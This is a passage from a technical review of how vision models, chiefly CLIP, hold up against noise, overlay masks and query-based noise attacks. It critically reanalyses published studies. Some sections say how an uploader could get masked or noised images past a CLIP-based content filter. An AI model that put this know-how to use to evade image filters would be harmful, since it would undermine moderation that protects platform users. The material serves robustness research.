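| Aircraft | 68.8%; 31.5% | 69.6%; 44.8% |
| Birds | 67.3%; 26.0% | 65.9%; 31.1% |
| Cars | 84.8%; 54.8% | 83.2%; 55.3% |

Average pooling was better under noise on all five, by between 0.5 and 13.3 points, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

If a pooling window holds nine equal values with added noise of σ = 0.1, average pooling gives the correct value on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1/3, or 0.033. Max pooling almost always gives a value that is too high, by 0.149 on average, and its mean squared error is 23 times that of average pooling. If one value is far above the others, max pooling nearly always picks it, and the error is the noise on that single value.

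Salt-and-pepper noise can distort max pooling much more than average pooling. If pooling acted directly on a mid-grey patch of nine pixels, one white dot would turn the output of max pooling fully white but raise the average by only 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues suggest median pooling for such noise because, on a flat patch, it recovers the correct value as long as noise affects fewer than half the pixels. These results matter less for ViTs, which have no pooling layer in the stem.

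### CLIP's normalisation constants

Kim and colleagues trace CLIP's apparent weakness to normalisation, which subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each colour channel and divides by a constant $s$. Many supervised ViTs use the "Inception" constants, with $s = 0.5$ for every channel, while CLIP uses 0.269 for red, 0.261 for green and 0.276 for blue.

If noise adds $n$ to a pixel value $x$, the network receives

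$$\frac{x + n - \mu}{s} = \frac{x-\mu}{s} + \frac{n}{s}$$

Noise of 0.1 in the green channel becomes 0.2 after division by 0.5 and 0.38 after division by 0.261, which is about 1.9 times as large.

To connect this to the network's output, Kim and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the normalised input. For a perturbation $\eta$ of the original pixels, the change in the output $F$ satisfies

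$$\|F(x+\eta) - F(x)\| \ \le\ \frac{L}{s_{\min}}\,\|\eta\|$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest of the three constants. With the same $L$, the upper limit is 1.91 times higher for CLIP. The limit applies to any perturbation, including salt-and-pepper noise and gradient attacks.

Dividing by a smaller constant amplifies the picture along with the noise, so a higher limit doesn't mean that the output changes more. Two neighbouring green values that differ by 0.3 become 0.6 apart with the Inception constant and 1.15 apart with CLIP's. Noise of 0.1 is scaled by the same factor, so the difference remains three times as large as the noise in both cases.

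The comparison also assumes that $L$ is the same for both networks. If a network built for $s = 0.5$ is switched to CLIP's constants, multiplying the first layer's weights by about 0.54, with a small adjustment for each channel and for the different means, leaves its output unchanged for every image, noisy or clean. Its $L$ falls by about as much as $1/s_{\min}$ rises, so the factor of 1.91 almost disappears. Training can make such adjustments.

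Kim and colleagues tested the bound using random linear maps, and it came within 3% of the measured worst case. This confirms the algebra but does not show how trained networks respond to random noise, most of which is far from the worst direction.

### Changing the constants

The stronger evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which Kim and colleagues trained existing ViT-B/16 networks further on five smaller datasets with different constants. Here are OpenAI's CLIP and a supervised ViT that had learned from ImageNet-21K:

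| Dataset | CLIP, own constants: clean; noisy | CLIP, $s = 0.5$: clean; noisy | Supervised, $s = 0.5$: clean; noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 91.9%; 70.2% | 93.2%; 77.3% | 95.6%; 92.6% |
| Caltech-101 objects | 91.7%; 76.9% | 95.4%; 86.9% | 96.6%; 95.4% |
| Aircraft | 61.9%; 49.1% | 73.4%; 66.0% | 77.3%; 71.0% |
| Birds | 81.8%; 57.7% | 83.3%; 65.1% | 88.7%; 83.7% |
| Cars | 85.3%; 72.4% | 89.5%; 80.2% | 88.3%; 83.3% |

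Changing the constants helped CLIP, closing between 28% (birds) and 77% (aircraft) of its gap to the supervised model under noise. The largest gain was on pets, where the accuracy of a LAION-trained CLIP rose from 54.0% to 75.6% under noise and from 90.5% to 92.8% on clean images.

The bound poorly predicts the size of these gains. It improves by a factor of 1.91 for every network given the new constants, but across the five datasets, accuracy on noisy images rose by 3.5 to 21.6 points for the CLIP models and by only 0.3 to 2.4 points for two supervised ViTs trained with the AugReg recipe.

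A third set of constants, the usual ImageNet ones of about 0.225, makes the bound roughly 17% worse than CLIP's own constants do. On pets, the ImageNet constants lowered OpenAI's CLIP's accuracy on noisy images from 70.2% to 58.4% and on clean images from 91.9% to 90.7%. On Caltech-101, they raised noisy accuracy slightly, from 76.9% to 77.7%, and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 91.8%.

CLIP's clean accuracy on aircraft rose by 11.5 points with the Inception constants, which a bound on noise sensitivity cannot explain. The constants may also have affected how well the fine-tuning worked, for example by changing the size of the weight updates in the first layer. A better-trained model could then resist noise better.

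Kim and colleagues examined another possible cause, the extra normalisation layer before the main network in CLIP's ViTs. This layer is unlikely to be the weakness, because ViTs trained with it did better under noise. Their top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the model's first five choices) fell from 94.14% to 76.13%, compared with a fall from 93.84% to 68.96% without the layer.

They also replaced single blocks of CLIP's weights with blocks from a supervised ViT before fine-tuning. This helped only a little at best, and they conclude that the weights are not the main cause. The result is weak evidence about whether contrastive training itself makes the weights more sensitive to noise, because each block was trained alongside the other blocks of its original model. Replacing the second block, for instance, reduced clean accuracy on pets to 40.7%.

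Zero-shot CLIP would need a separate test, because the fine-tuning experiments don't show whether switching to $s = 0.5$ would raise or lower its accuracy. Its weights are fixed, so the switch would roughly halve the contrast of both the picture and the noise that the network receives.

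## Overlaid textures and masks, tested on models and people

People are used to looking past a regular pattern over a scene, such as a fence or a window screen. The CAPTCHA service hCaptcha relies on this ability when it puts geometric shapes over its pictures to stop bots. Jabary and colleagues collected 1,600 hCaptcha pictures, labelled them by hand and ran several classifiers on them. The best, an OpenCLIP model, classified 94.4% of them correctly. The misclassified pictures contained visible masks along with changes too faint to see, so the researchers rebuilt the masks and tested them separately. In trial runs, adding an FGSM perturbation to a mask generally worsened a score that combined accuracy loss with image quality.

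### Circles, squares, diamonds and knits

The main tests used ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes such as golf balls and parachutes. For the full-size test, Jabary and colleagues took 2,000 images and kept only those that every model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and any drop equals the attack success rate. For the small-image test, they shrank all of the roughly 10,000 ImageNette images to 128 pixels square, a standard CAPTCHA size.

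These are the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, for a CLIP model with a ViT-H/14 image encoder, a size larger than ViT-L/14:

| Mask | 20% opacity: full-size; small | 30%: full-size; small | 40%: full-size; small | 50%: full-size; small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 4.2; 21.2 | 11.8; 47.8 | 27.6; 71.4 | 49.4; 85.6 |
| Square | 1.8; 10.8 | 3.3; 26.9 | 12.6; 55.8 | 31.5; 78.9 |
| Diamond | 0.7; 5.3 | 1.4; 10.6 | 3.1; 18.8 | 7.4; 32.9 |

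The model classified 93.1% of the small images correctly without a mask, but less than 8% with circles at 50% opacity. On full-size images, diamonds at 20% opacity instead raised the model's average confidence in the right class by about half a point. This fits the geometric argument that a fixed overlay can move an image away from the decision boundary as well as towards it.

Image size doesn't explain the whole gap between 49 and 86 points. The full-size test left out every picture that any of the models had got wrong, and the remaining pictures were probably easier to recognise under a mask too. In a separate full-size test without this selection, circles lowered the same model's accuracy by 48.2 points at 43% opacity and 70.8 at 54%, which suggests about 63 points at 50%. All the drops in that test are multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be with 500 images rather than the 5,000 the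 paper describes.

The knit mask appeared only in this separate test and had little effect on accuracy. At 66% opacity, it lowered the ViT-H/14's accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 80.2 points for circles.

The models probably ranked all 1,000 ImageNet classes, although the pictures came from only ten. With circles at the highest opacity, the correct class fell an average of 311 places in the ranking, which would be impossible with ten options.

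### Which models the masks fooled

| Model, as labelled in the study | Circle, 50%: full-size; small | Square, 50%: full-size; small | Diamond, 50%: full-size; small |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 | 29.9; 67.1 | 26.6; 60.1 | 11.7; 42.8 |
| EVA02 | 43.6; 70.2 | 41.7; 70.0 | 26.3; 55.3 |
| ViT-H-14 | 49.4; 85.6 | 31.5; 78.9 | 7.4; 32.9 |
| ResNet | 59.9; 80.1 | 67.7; 88.4 | 68.7; 86.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 62.1; 83.2 | 55.9; 73.5 | 34.4; 60.6 |
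| RoBERTa-L | 62.9; 91.1 | 52.8; 86.2 | 25.1; 59.7 |
| RoBERTa-B | 90.1; 84.3 | 83.9; 82.8 | 61.1; 70.5 |

Diamonds were the weakest of these three masks for every model except the ResNet, where they did more damage than circles. The best mask therefore depends somewhat on the model, but circles worked well on all of them.

Several of the labels are misleading. RoBERTa is a language model and can't classify images on its own. The study probably used two OpenCLIP models that pair a RoBERTa-type text encoder with a ViT image encoder. Jabary and colleagues chose them because they were "supposed to be robust against adversarial attacks", but the "robustly optimized" in RoBERTa's full name refers to how the language model was trained, which is no reason to expect the image encoder to withstand masks.

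The "ResNet" is also unlikely to be an ordinary ResNet, because its full label, ResNet50x64, matches the largest of OpenAI's CLIP ResNets. ViT-H-14 is almost certainly the same model as an Apple CLIP model that the study lists separately. Their accuracy figures are identical, and ViT-H-14's full label ends in "quickgelu", CLIP's activation function.

So the nine labels probably cover eight models, all of them contrastive. This makes the results more useful for judging attacks on CLIP, but they provide little evidence about conventional classifiers. The study also did not test people.

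### Thirty-six models and more masks

Zimmerli and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the CAPTCHA study, tested 36 models on six kinds of change:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- the circle mask
- new masks made of polygons
- objects cut out and placed on new backgrounds
- the ImageNet-C corruptions
- ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sketches and other renditions

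Twelve of the models were CLIP models, which classified images zero-shot among 1,000 classes, and four were SigLIP models. The researchers applied each mask to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so these results are much more precise than those of the CAPTCHA study.

The table gives attack success rates for some of the contrastive models. The sparse mask has triangles in a four-by-four grid, and the dense one has hexagons in a seven-by-seven grid. Both are at 50% opacity.

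| Model and training data | Circles, 20% | Circles, 31% | Circles, 43% | Circles, 55% | Sparse triangles | Dense hexagons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 36.0% | 62.1% | 83.2% | 95.3% | 68.3% | 95.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION (2 billion images) | 27.9% | 55.2% | 80.9% | 95.1% | 69.0% | 94.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 18.3% | 39.7% | 65.5% | 86.6% | 38.8% | 78.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 25.6% | 43.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% | 32.4% | 68.9% |
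| CLIP ViT-L/14, DFN-2B | 15.0% | 35.5% | 63.2% | 87.7% | 27.3% | 79.0% |
| CLIP EVA02-L/14 | 11.6% | 24.9% | 44.9% | 69.8% | 21.8% | 62.2% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 11.8% | 30.9% | 59.6% | 86.8% | 24.2% | 87.4% |
| SigLIP, base | 12.8% | 28.0% | 54.7% | 81.8% | 47.7% | 83.1% |
| SigLIP 2, base | 15.8% | 34.7% | 61.8% | 85.4% | 47.7% | 79.9% |
| SigLIP, large (SO400) | 13.0% | 28.1% | 48.7% | 71.7% | 16.5% | 50.4% |
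| SigLIP 2, large (SO400) | 11.8% | 24.0% | 42.0% | 65.9% | 16.0% | 43.1% |

At the same opacity, the choice of pattern changed the success rate by a factor of up to 3.6. Against the ViT-H/14, sparse triangles succeeded 24.2% of the time. Adding more concentric triangles made no difference (24.1%), but a denser grid of triangles raised the rate to 52.6%, a sparse grid of hexagons raised it to 64.8%, and a dense grid of hexagons raised it to 87.4%. Some of this difference may come from how much of the picture each pattern covered, since a regular hexagon has twice the area of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the same circle.

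Model rankings also change with opacity. The DFN-2B version of ViT-L/14 resisted faint circles much better than OpenAI's version but did worse once the opacity reached 43%. Apple built the DFN datasets by filtering web images for quality. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest the filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects, but they didn't check the training images.

An attacker who knows only that a service uses a contrastive model could reasonably pick circles. At 55% opacity, circles were the most successful change in the study for 12 of the 16 contrastive models and were within about two points of the top change for the other four. Neither study tested whether people can still recognise pictures behind circles this opaque.

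For all 36 models, the most successful change was a mask. This doesn't show that masks work better than noise, because the ImageNet-C figures average over 19 types of corruption at each severity. In a separate benchmark, an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 lost about 91% of its accuracy under Gaussian noise at the highest severity, slightly more than the two CLIP ViT-B/16 models in this study lost with circles.

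### Contrastive and supervised models under masks

Zimmerli and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 27.9% for contrastive models and 34.3% for supervised ones. Breaking the averages down by kind of change shows where the difference comes from:

| Kind of change | 16 contrastive models | 9 supervised models |
|---|---|---|
| Circle masks | 50.6% | 50.4% |
| Polygon masks | 45.6% | 51.8% |
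| Paintings and sketches (ImageNet-R) | 11.5% | 44.7% |
| All six kinds | 27.9% | 34.3% |
| All except ImageNet-R | 31.2% | 32.2% |

Most of the contrastive models' lead comes from ImageNet-R. These models train on captioned web images, which include many paintings and sketches. That training doesn't help against circles, which caused errors about equally often in both groups.

The supervised models also vary widely. Circles at 55% opacity fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but a Swin V2 transformer on only 12.2%, a far lower rate than for any contrastive model. Contrastive training is therefore not the main factor in how well a model resists masks.

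### Scaling with data and model size

Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the average attack success rate over all six kinds of change, in percent, to the number of training images $D$ and the number of parameters $N$. Fitting each separately gave

$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16 \log_{10} D$$

$$\text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39 \log_{10} N$$

Ten times as much data goes with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually train on more data, and the correlation between the two in this sample is 0.59. Fitting both together gave

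$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46 \log_{10} D - 12.53 \log_{10} N$$

With model size held fixed, ten times the data is associated with a reduction of only half a point. If these are ordinary least-squares fits, the other 2.7 points in the first equation come from model size, and models with ten times the data were on average about 1.6 times as large.

The joint fit is a better guide to the separate effects, but it isn't based on a controlled experiment, because the 36 existing models differ in architecture, resolution and data quality as well as in size. Four CLIP ViT-L/14 models that Zimmerli and colleagues compare in detail have the same number of parameters, yet their overall success rates range from 18.5% to 27.1%. According to the joint fit, a model would have to be nearly five times as large to produce a difference of that size.

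The parameter counts also include CLIP's text encoder, whose embeddings a corrupted image can't affect. A ViT-B/16 is listed with 149.6 million parameters in CLIP but 88.3 million as a supervised classifier. SigLIP 2's base model has 375 million parameters and SigLIP's has 203 million, although both use a base-size image encoder with 16-pixel patches. Circles had a higher average success rate against SigLIP 2 (49.4%) than against SigLIP (44.3%), while polygons had nearly the same rate against both.

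Larger models are not always more robust to the strongest masks either. Dense hexagons fooled Apple's ViT-H/14 87.4% of the time and its ViT-L/14 79.0% of the time, even though ViT-H/14 has 2.3 times as many parameters and was trained on 2.5 times as many images.

### What people recognised behind a mask

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested whether people could see through the dense hexagons. Six people classified 25 random ImageNette pictures at each opacity, choosing among the ten ImageNette classes without a time limit. The researchers gave five models the same ten options and tested them on the whole dataset:

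| | No mask | 25% opacity | 38% opacity | 50% opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 100.0% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 99.7% | 98.2% | 90.0% | 59.5% |
| DINOv2, base | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on masks | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |

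The six participants together gave 150 answers at each opacity, and ten of those at 50% opacity were wrong. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at 50% opacity would be about 88% to 96%. The true uncertainty is larger, because answers from the same person are not independent and six volunteers may not be typical.

CLIP's accuracy of 69.1% is still far below that range, which is good evidence that the mask makes CLIP misclassify pictures that most people recognise. The gap between people and the two best models at 50% opacity is much less certain. Zimmerli and colleagues write that people consistently outperformed all the models, but in their own figures three models scored higher than people at 25% opacity, and the fine-tuned ResNet-50 was also ahead at 38%.

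They also state that, at 50% opacity, the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people got right. But 13% is the models' error rate on the whole dataset. Finding the share that people got right would require comparing the models' and people's answers on the same images.

The ten-class task matters as much as the number of volunteers. With ten options, dense hexagons lowered CLIP's accuracy from 99.3% to 69.1%, a relative fall of 30%. With 1,000 options, the attack success rate against what appears to be the same model was 78.9%. The human test is a better comparison for the first figure than for the second, because participants had to tell apart classes such as dogs and parachutes, which is easy even behind hexagons. They did not have to tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, which people find hard even without a mask.

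The ten-class result is more relevant to a filter with a few broad categories. It suggests that a single image uploaded with this mask would get past CLIP roughly three times in ten, while nearly everyone could still recognise it.

### Training a model to ignore masks

A defender can add masked pictures to the training data. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks for three epochs (passes through the data), with masks at 25% opacity on half of the images:

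1. One network saw only sparse triangles in a single colour scheme.
2. Another saw the same triangles in two colour schemes.
3. The last saw random polygon masks in both colour schemes.

All three networks performed well on new shapes, grid densities and rotations. On masks of pentagons and 20-sided polygons, attack success rates stayed below 16%, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on masks at 25% opacity also helped against masks at 50%. In the ten-class test, the network trained only on sparse triangles correctly classified 87.2% of the pictures behind dense hexagons, compared with 26.2% for the ordinary network. The training lowered accuracy on clean images from 80% to between 75% and 77%.

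The defence was weaker against new colours. The network trained on one colour scheme did worse on the other two, and all three networks did worse on a scheme that none had seen. Training on two colour schemes reduced the problem, and random masks reduced it further. An attacker could therefore get around much of the defence by recolouring the mask, which is easier than designing a new one.

The networks had apparently learned to ignore particular colours more than patterns in general. None of them was a contrastive model. Fine-tuning CLIP on masks might work differently, since CLIP has already been trained on a much wider range of images and could lose some of its zero-shot ability.

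### LAION-C

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary corruptions have become a poor test for models trained on web data, because these models have already seen similar corruptions in training. They searched LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-2B, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage like those in ImageNet-C.

They supported the argument with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two collections of images are in a network's feature space. Using features from a CLIP image encoder, they measured a distance from LAION of about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their new benchmark. Without a figure for clean ImageNet photos, it's unclear how much of the 40 comes from the corruptions.

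Training on some noisy pictures is also not enough to make a model resist strong noise. The OpenCLIP model that lost 91% of its accuracy to Gaussian noise was trained on LAION-2B.

The new benchmark, LAION-C, has six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces square tiles with other photos of a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
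- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with up to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
- Stickers pastes on up to 1,200 small patches from other photos.

The last two are also overlays, but much heavier than the CAPTCHA masks. Shapes hide 62% of the object at the mildest strength and 93% at the harshest, and stickers hide 66% to 92%.

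Li and colleagues tested 19 people in a laboratory, with 600 pictures each. Participants saw a picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose among 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. Random guessing would be right 6% of the time. The two CLIP models in this table had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the results are not zero-shot:

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | CLIP ViT-H/14, fine-tuned |
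|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 52.6% | 45.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 49.8% | 51.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 55.4% | 64.4% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 22.4% | 24.6% |

Both CLIP models did much better than people on geometric shapes, the reverse of what happened with dense hexagons. This is probably mainly because half-transparent hexagons leave the whole image faintly visible, while LAION-C's shapes leave a few clear gaps. Li and colleagues suspect that models use whatever shows through those gaps, including the background. The time limit may also have held people back.

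Most of the errors under heavy shapes or stickers would not count as successful attacks, because people usually failed to recognise the object too. But a model can match people's average accuracy and still fail on many pictures that they recognise. Li and colleagues measured how far the errors of models and people coincide with the error consistency

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. $\kappa$ is 1 if they err on exactly the same pictures and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The models scored no higher than about 0.45.

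Suppose a person is right on 50% of the pictures, a model is right on 60%, and $\kappa$ is 0.3. Then $p_e$ is 0.5 and $p_o$ is 0.65, so exactly one of them is right on 35% of the pictures. Since the model leads by ten points, it alone is right on 22.5% and the person alone on 12.5%. The distortion would work as an attack on that 12.5%, provided the model had classified the clean versions correctly, even though the model is more accurate overall.

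### Shape and texture

A common explanation for errors under overlays is that image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape. The standard test uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A model's shape bias is the share of its decisions that match the shape, out of all those that match either the shape or the texture.

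In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) measured shape bias in 84 zero-shot CLIP models and found it higher than in models trained on ImageNet. A CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 0.575, but a ViT-B/16 scored 0.473, so it still followed texture slightly more often than shape. Larger models did not necessarily have a stronger shape bias.

Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the two scores to 0.401 and 0.345. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned with a contrastive loss on the same images, the scores hardly changed, at 0.561 and 0.448. Shape bias therefore seems to depend more on matching images with text than on which images a model sees. Fine-tuning at a higher resolution lowered shape bias in all seven pairs they compared.

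Shape bias also changes during CLIP's original training. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed one OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 from random weights to epoch 65. Its texture bias and its sensitivity to Gaussian noise both peaked early and then declined, and the correlation between the two curves was 0.618. They measured noise sensitivity as the relative fall in accuracy on 100 classes of small images.

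That is weak evidence that texture bias causes sensitivity to noise. Many properties of a model rise or fall during training, and any two of them will correlate even if neither affects the other. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues propose a shared cause, a gradual shift from local detail to more abstract features. This explanation fits the curves, but they didn't test it separately.

If relying on shape protected models against overlays, ViT-B/32 should resist masks better than ViT-B/16. Zimmerli and colleagues found the opposite:

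| Mask | Three CLIP ViT-B/32 models | Two CLIP B/16 models |
|---|---|---|
| Circles, 20% opacity | 27.3% to 36.0% | 18.3% to 19.8% |
| Circles, 55% opacity | 94.1% to 95.3% | 86.6% to 88.4% |
| Sparse triangles, 50% | 68.3% to 80.4% | 38.8% to 40.0% |
| Dense hexagons, 50% | 92.8% to 95.5% | 78.9% to 83.5% |

The comparison is indirect, since the two studies may not have used the same models and the B/16 models had different training data. Patch size may also matter. But the B/32 models did worse on every mask, so a stronger shape bias wasn't enough to protect them. That bias could even hurt them, because a mask made of circles or hexagons adds strong false outlines to the picture.

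CLIP wasn't consistently more or less robust than supervised models either. A supervised ViT-B/16 resisted circles slightly better than CLIP's ViT-B/16 at all four opacities, but sparse triangles at 50% opacity fooled the supervised model 58.5% of the time, compared with 38.8% for CLIP's.

LAION-C's two overlays also affect models in opposite ways. The large version of BEiT v2, a transformer that learned partly by filling in hidden patches of images, scored 11.8% on geometric shapes and 43.8% on stickers. The fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 55.4% on shapes and 22.4% on stickers. No single measure of texture bias could predict both results, because the model that is much better on one overlay is much worse on the other.

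Texture might still help predict which wrong answer a model gives. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) tested ImageNet-trained networks on 362,880 synthetic, object-free pictures of 56 textures. A ResNet-50 classified more than 25,000 of these as objects with near-total confidence. Many of the associations make sense, such as grids with window screens and waffle patterns with waffle irons. A grid overlay could therefore make a model more likely to label a photo "window screen", though the paper tested neither overlays nor CLIP.

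They also report that over 90% of "natural adversarial examples", unaltered photos that models confidently misclassify, contain a texture that doesn't fit the true class. This result is partly built into the method, which identifies a photo's texture by comparing the model's output for the photo with its outputs for the texture pictures. If the model mistakes a photo for a honeycomb, the method will tend to find a honeycomb-like texture in it, whatever the photo looks like. Ten graduate students chose among four textures for each of 200 ordinary ImageNet photos and agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

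## Attacks that search over noise samples and corruption settings

In the benchmark and mask tests, researchers chose each corruption before the image reached the model. An attacker who sees the model's output can instead try several versions and keep one that works. The attacker doesn't always need a formal query interface. If a platform blocks prohibited images, an uploader whose post stays up knows which label the image got.

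A label shows an attacker only whether a change worked, but class scores also show how close a failed change came, which the attacker can use to find better settings.

### Raising the noise until the label changes

The simplest use of labels is to find out how much noise is enough. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, describe a Python library of attacks that includes Gaussian, uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. All three need only the predicted label and search for the lowest strength that changes it. In outline:

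1. Draw a random noise pattern $n$ with standard deviation 1.
2. Choose a small strength σ, add $\sigma n$ to the image and clip the result.
3. Query the model. If the label is still correct, raise σ and query again with the stronger noise.
4. When the label changes, record σ.
5. If there are queries left, start again with a new pattern. Keep the smallest σ recorded.

Testing one noise pattern in steps of 0.01 up to σ = 0.38, the top level in ImageNet-C, takes at most 38 queries. A binary search would take about six, but it can miss the smallest σ that changes the label if the label changes back at a higher σ. For salt-and-pepper noise, the share $p$ of affected pixels replaces σ.

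Rauber and colleagues built the library to measure robustness, which they define as the average size of the smallest change that fools the model. Any single attack can miss that change, so they recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change found. Using random noise alone would greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error.

Trying more patterns helps, with diminishing returns. For an image 0.25 from a single flat boundary, the best of $k$ patterns needs a strength of about $0.25/z$, where $z$ is the typical maximum of $k$ standard normal draws:

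| Patterns tried | $z$ | σ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.162 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.077 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.065 |

A thousand times as many patterns reduces the noise by a factor of only 2.5.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues makes far better use of labels. It starts from an image of random noise that the model does not assign to the original photo's correct class. In each round, the attack takes a random step that keeps the image at the same distance from the photo, then a small step towards the photo. It keeps the new image only if the model still gets it wrong.

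On a ResNet-50, the median final change had a mean squared size of $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$, or about 0.0003 per pixel value. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is 250 times larger per pixel value. Every step was random and the attacker saw only labels, but selecting steps turned the noise into a perturbation directed at one model's decision boundary.

### Repeated draws at a fixed strength

An attacker can also leave the strength alone and keep redrawing the noise. If one draw changes the label of image $i$ with probability $q_i$, at least one of $k$ independent draws succeeds with probability

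$$1-(1-q_i)^k$$

The share of images that the attacker can flip is the average of this expression over all images. It depends on how the probabilities vary between images, as these three cases show:

| Chance of a flip per draw | Average for one draw | Images flipped within 50 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every image | 5% | 92% |
| 10% for half the images, 0% for the rest | 5% | about 50% |
| 100% for one image in 20, 0% for the rest | 5% | 5% |

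A benchmark with one noise draw per image would give the same average accuracy in all three cases, so average accuracy under noise does not determine the risk under repeated queries. For a given average, the attacker succeeds most often when every image is equally vulnerable, because extra draws do not help with images whose predictions have already flipped or never will.

Real images are likely to differ a lot in how often noise flips them, because the chance of a flip falls steeply with distance from the boundary. With a flat boundary and σ = 0.12, an image at distance 0.1 flips on 20% of draws, while an image at distance 0.4 flips on 0.04%. Fifty draws would almost certainly flip the first image but would have a 2% chance of flipping the second.

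Measurements on convolutional networks show a similar spread. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, added 10,000 random noise patterns to each of 5,000 ImageNet images. Each pattern raised or lowered every pixel value by 16 of 255 levels, which is slightly weaker than the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The last column below assumes that images misclassified when clean were also misclassified under at least one pattern.

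| Network | Clean error | Error on at least one of 10,000 draws | Correct images flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 57.1% | 39% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 55.7% | 40% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 46.8% | 32% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 38.7% | 23% |
| Same, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 37.5% | 22% |

On Inception v3, a typical single pattern raised the error rate from 22.3% to 27.0%, equivalent to flipping about 6% of the correctly classified images. Drawing 10,000 patterns flipped only 32% of the correctly classified images, whereas 50 draws would have flipped about 95% if each image had a 6% chance of flipping on each draw.

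A defender needs many draws per image to measure this risk. If none of 50 draws flips the classifier's prediction, the chance of a flip could still be nearly 6% per draw, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 draws would almost certainly succeed.

### Perlin and Gabor noise

The 10,000 random patterns were nearly equal in effectiveness. Averaged over all images, Inception v3's error rate ranged from 26.0% with the least effective pattern to 27.9% with the most effective. More structured patterns vary much more in effectiveness, so an attacker gains more by searching among them.

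Co and colleagues used two kinds of procedural noise, textures that computer graphics programs generate from a formula. For Perlin noise, the program assigns a random direction to each point of a grid and blends smoothly between the points, which gives a cloudy pattern $p(x,y)$. The researchers added up copies at finer and finer scales and passed the sum through a sine function to create sharp bands:

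$$G(x,y) = \sin\!\Big(2\pi\phi \sum_{n=1}^{\Omega} p\big(2^{n-1}x/\lambda_x,\ 2^{n-1}y/\lambda_y\big)\Big)$$

The four settings are the wavelengths $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$, the number of scales $\Omega$ and the band frequency $\phi$. Gabor noise scatters copies of a small, blurred patch of stripes across the image. Its settings are the width, spacing and angle of the stripe pattern and the number of directions the stripes run in.

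They drew 1,000 random settings for each kind, with the same limit of 16 levels per pixel value. These are the error rates on Inception v3, including the 22.3% of images that it misclassified when clean:

| Pattern | Random noise | Gabor | Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective | 26.0% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| Median | 27.0% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| Most effective | 27.9% | 61.8% | 73.2% |

The median Perlin pattern changed the classifier's prediction on roughly 46% of the correctly classified images, without any queries. Its advantage over random noise doesn't come from a larger L2 norm, because the random noise moved every value by the full 16 levels that the limit allows. This fits the theoretical prediction that structured noise works better when it lies in directions the classifier is sensitive to.

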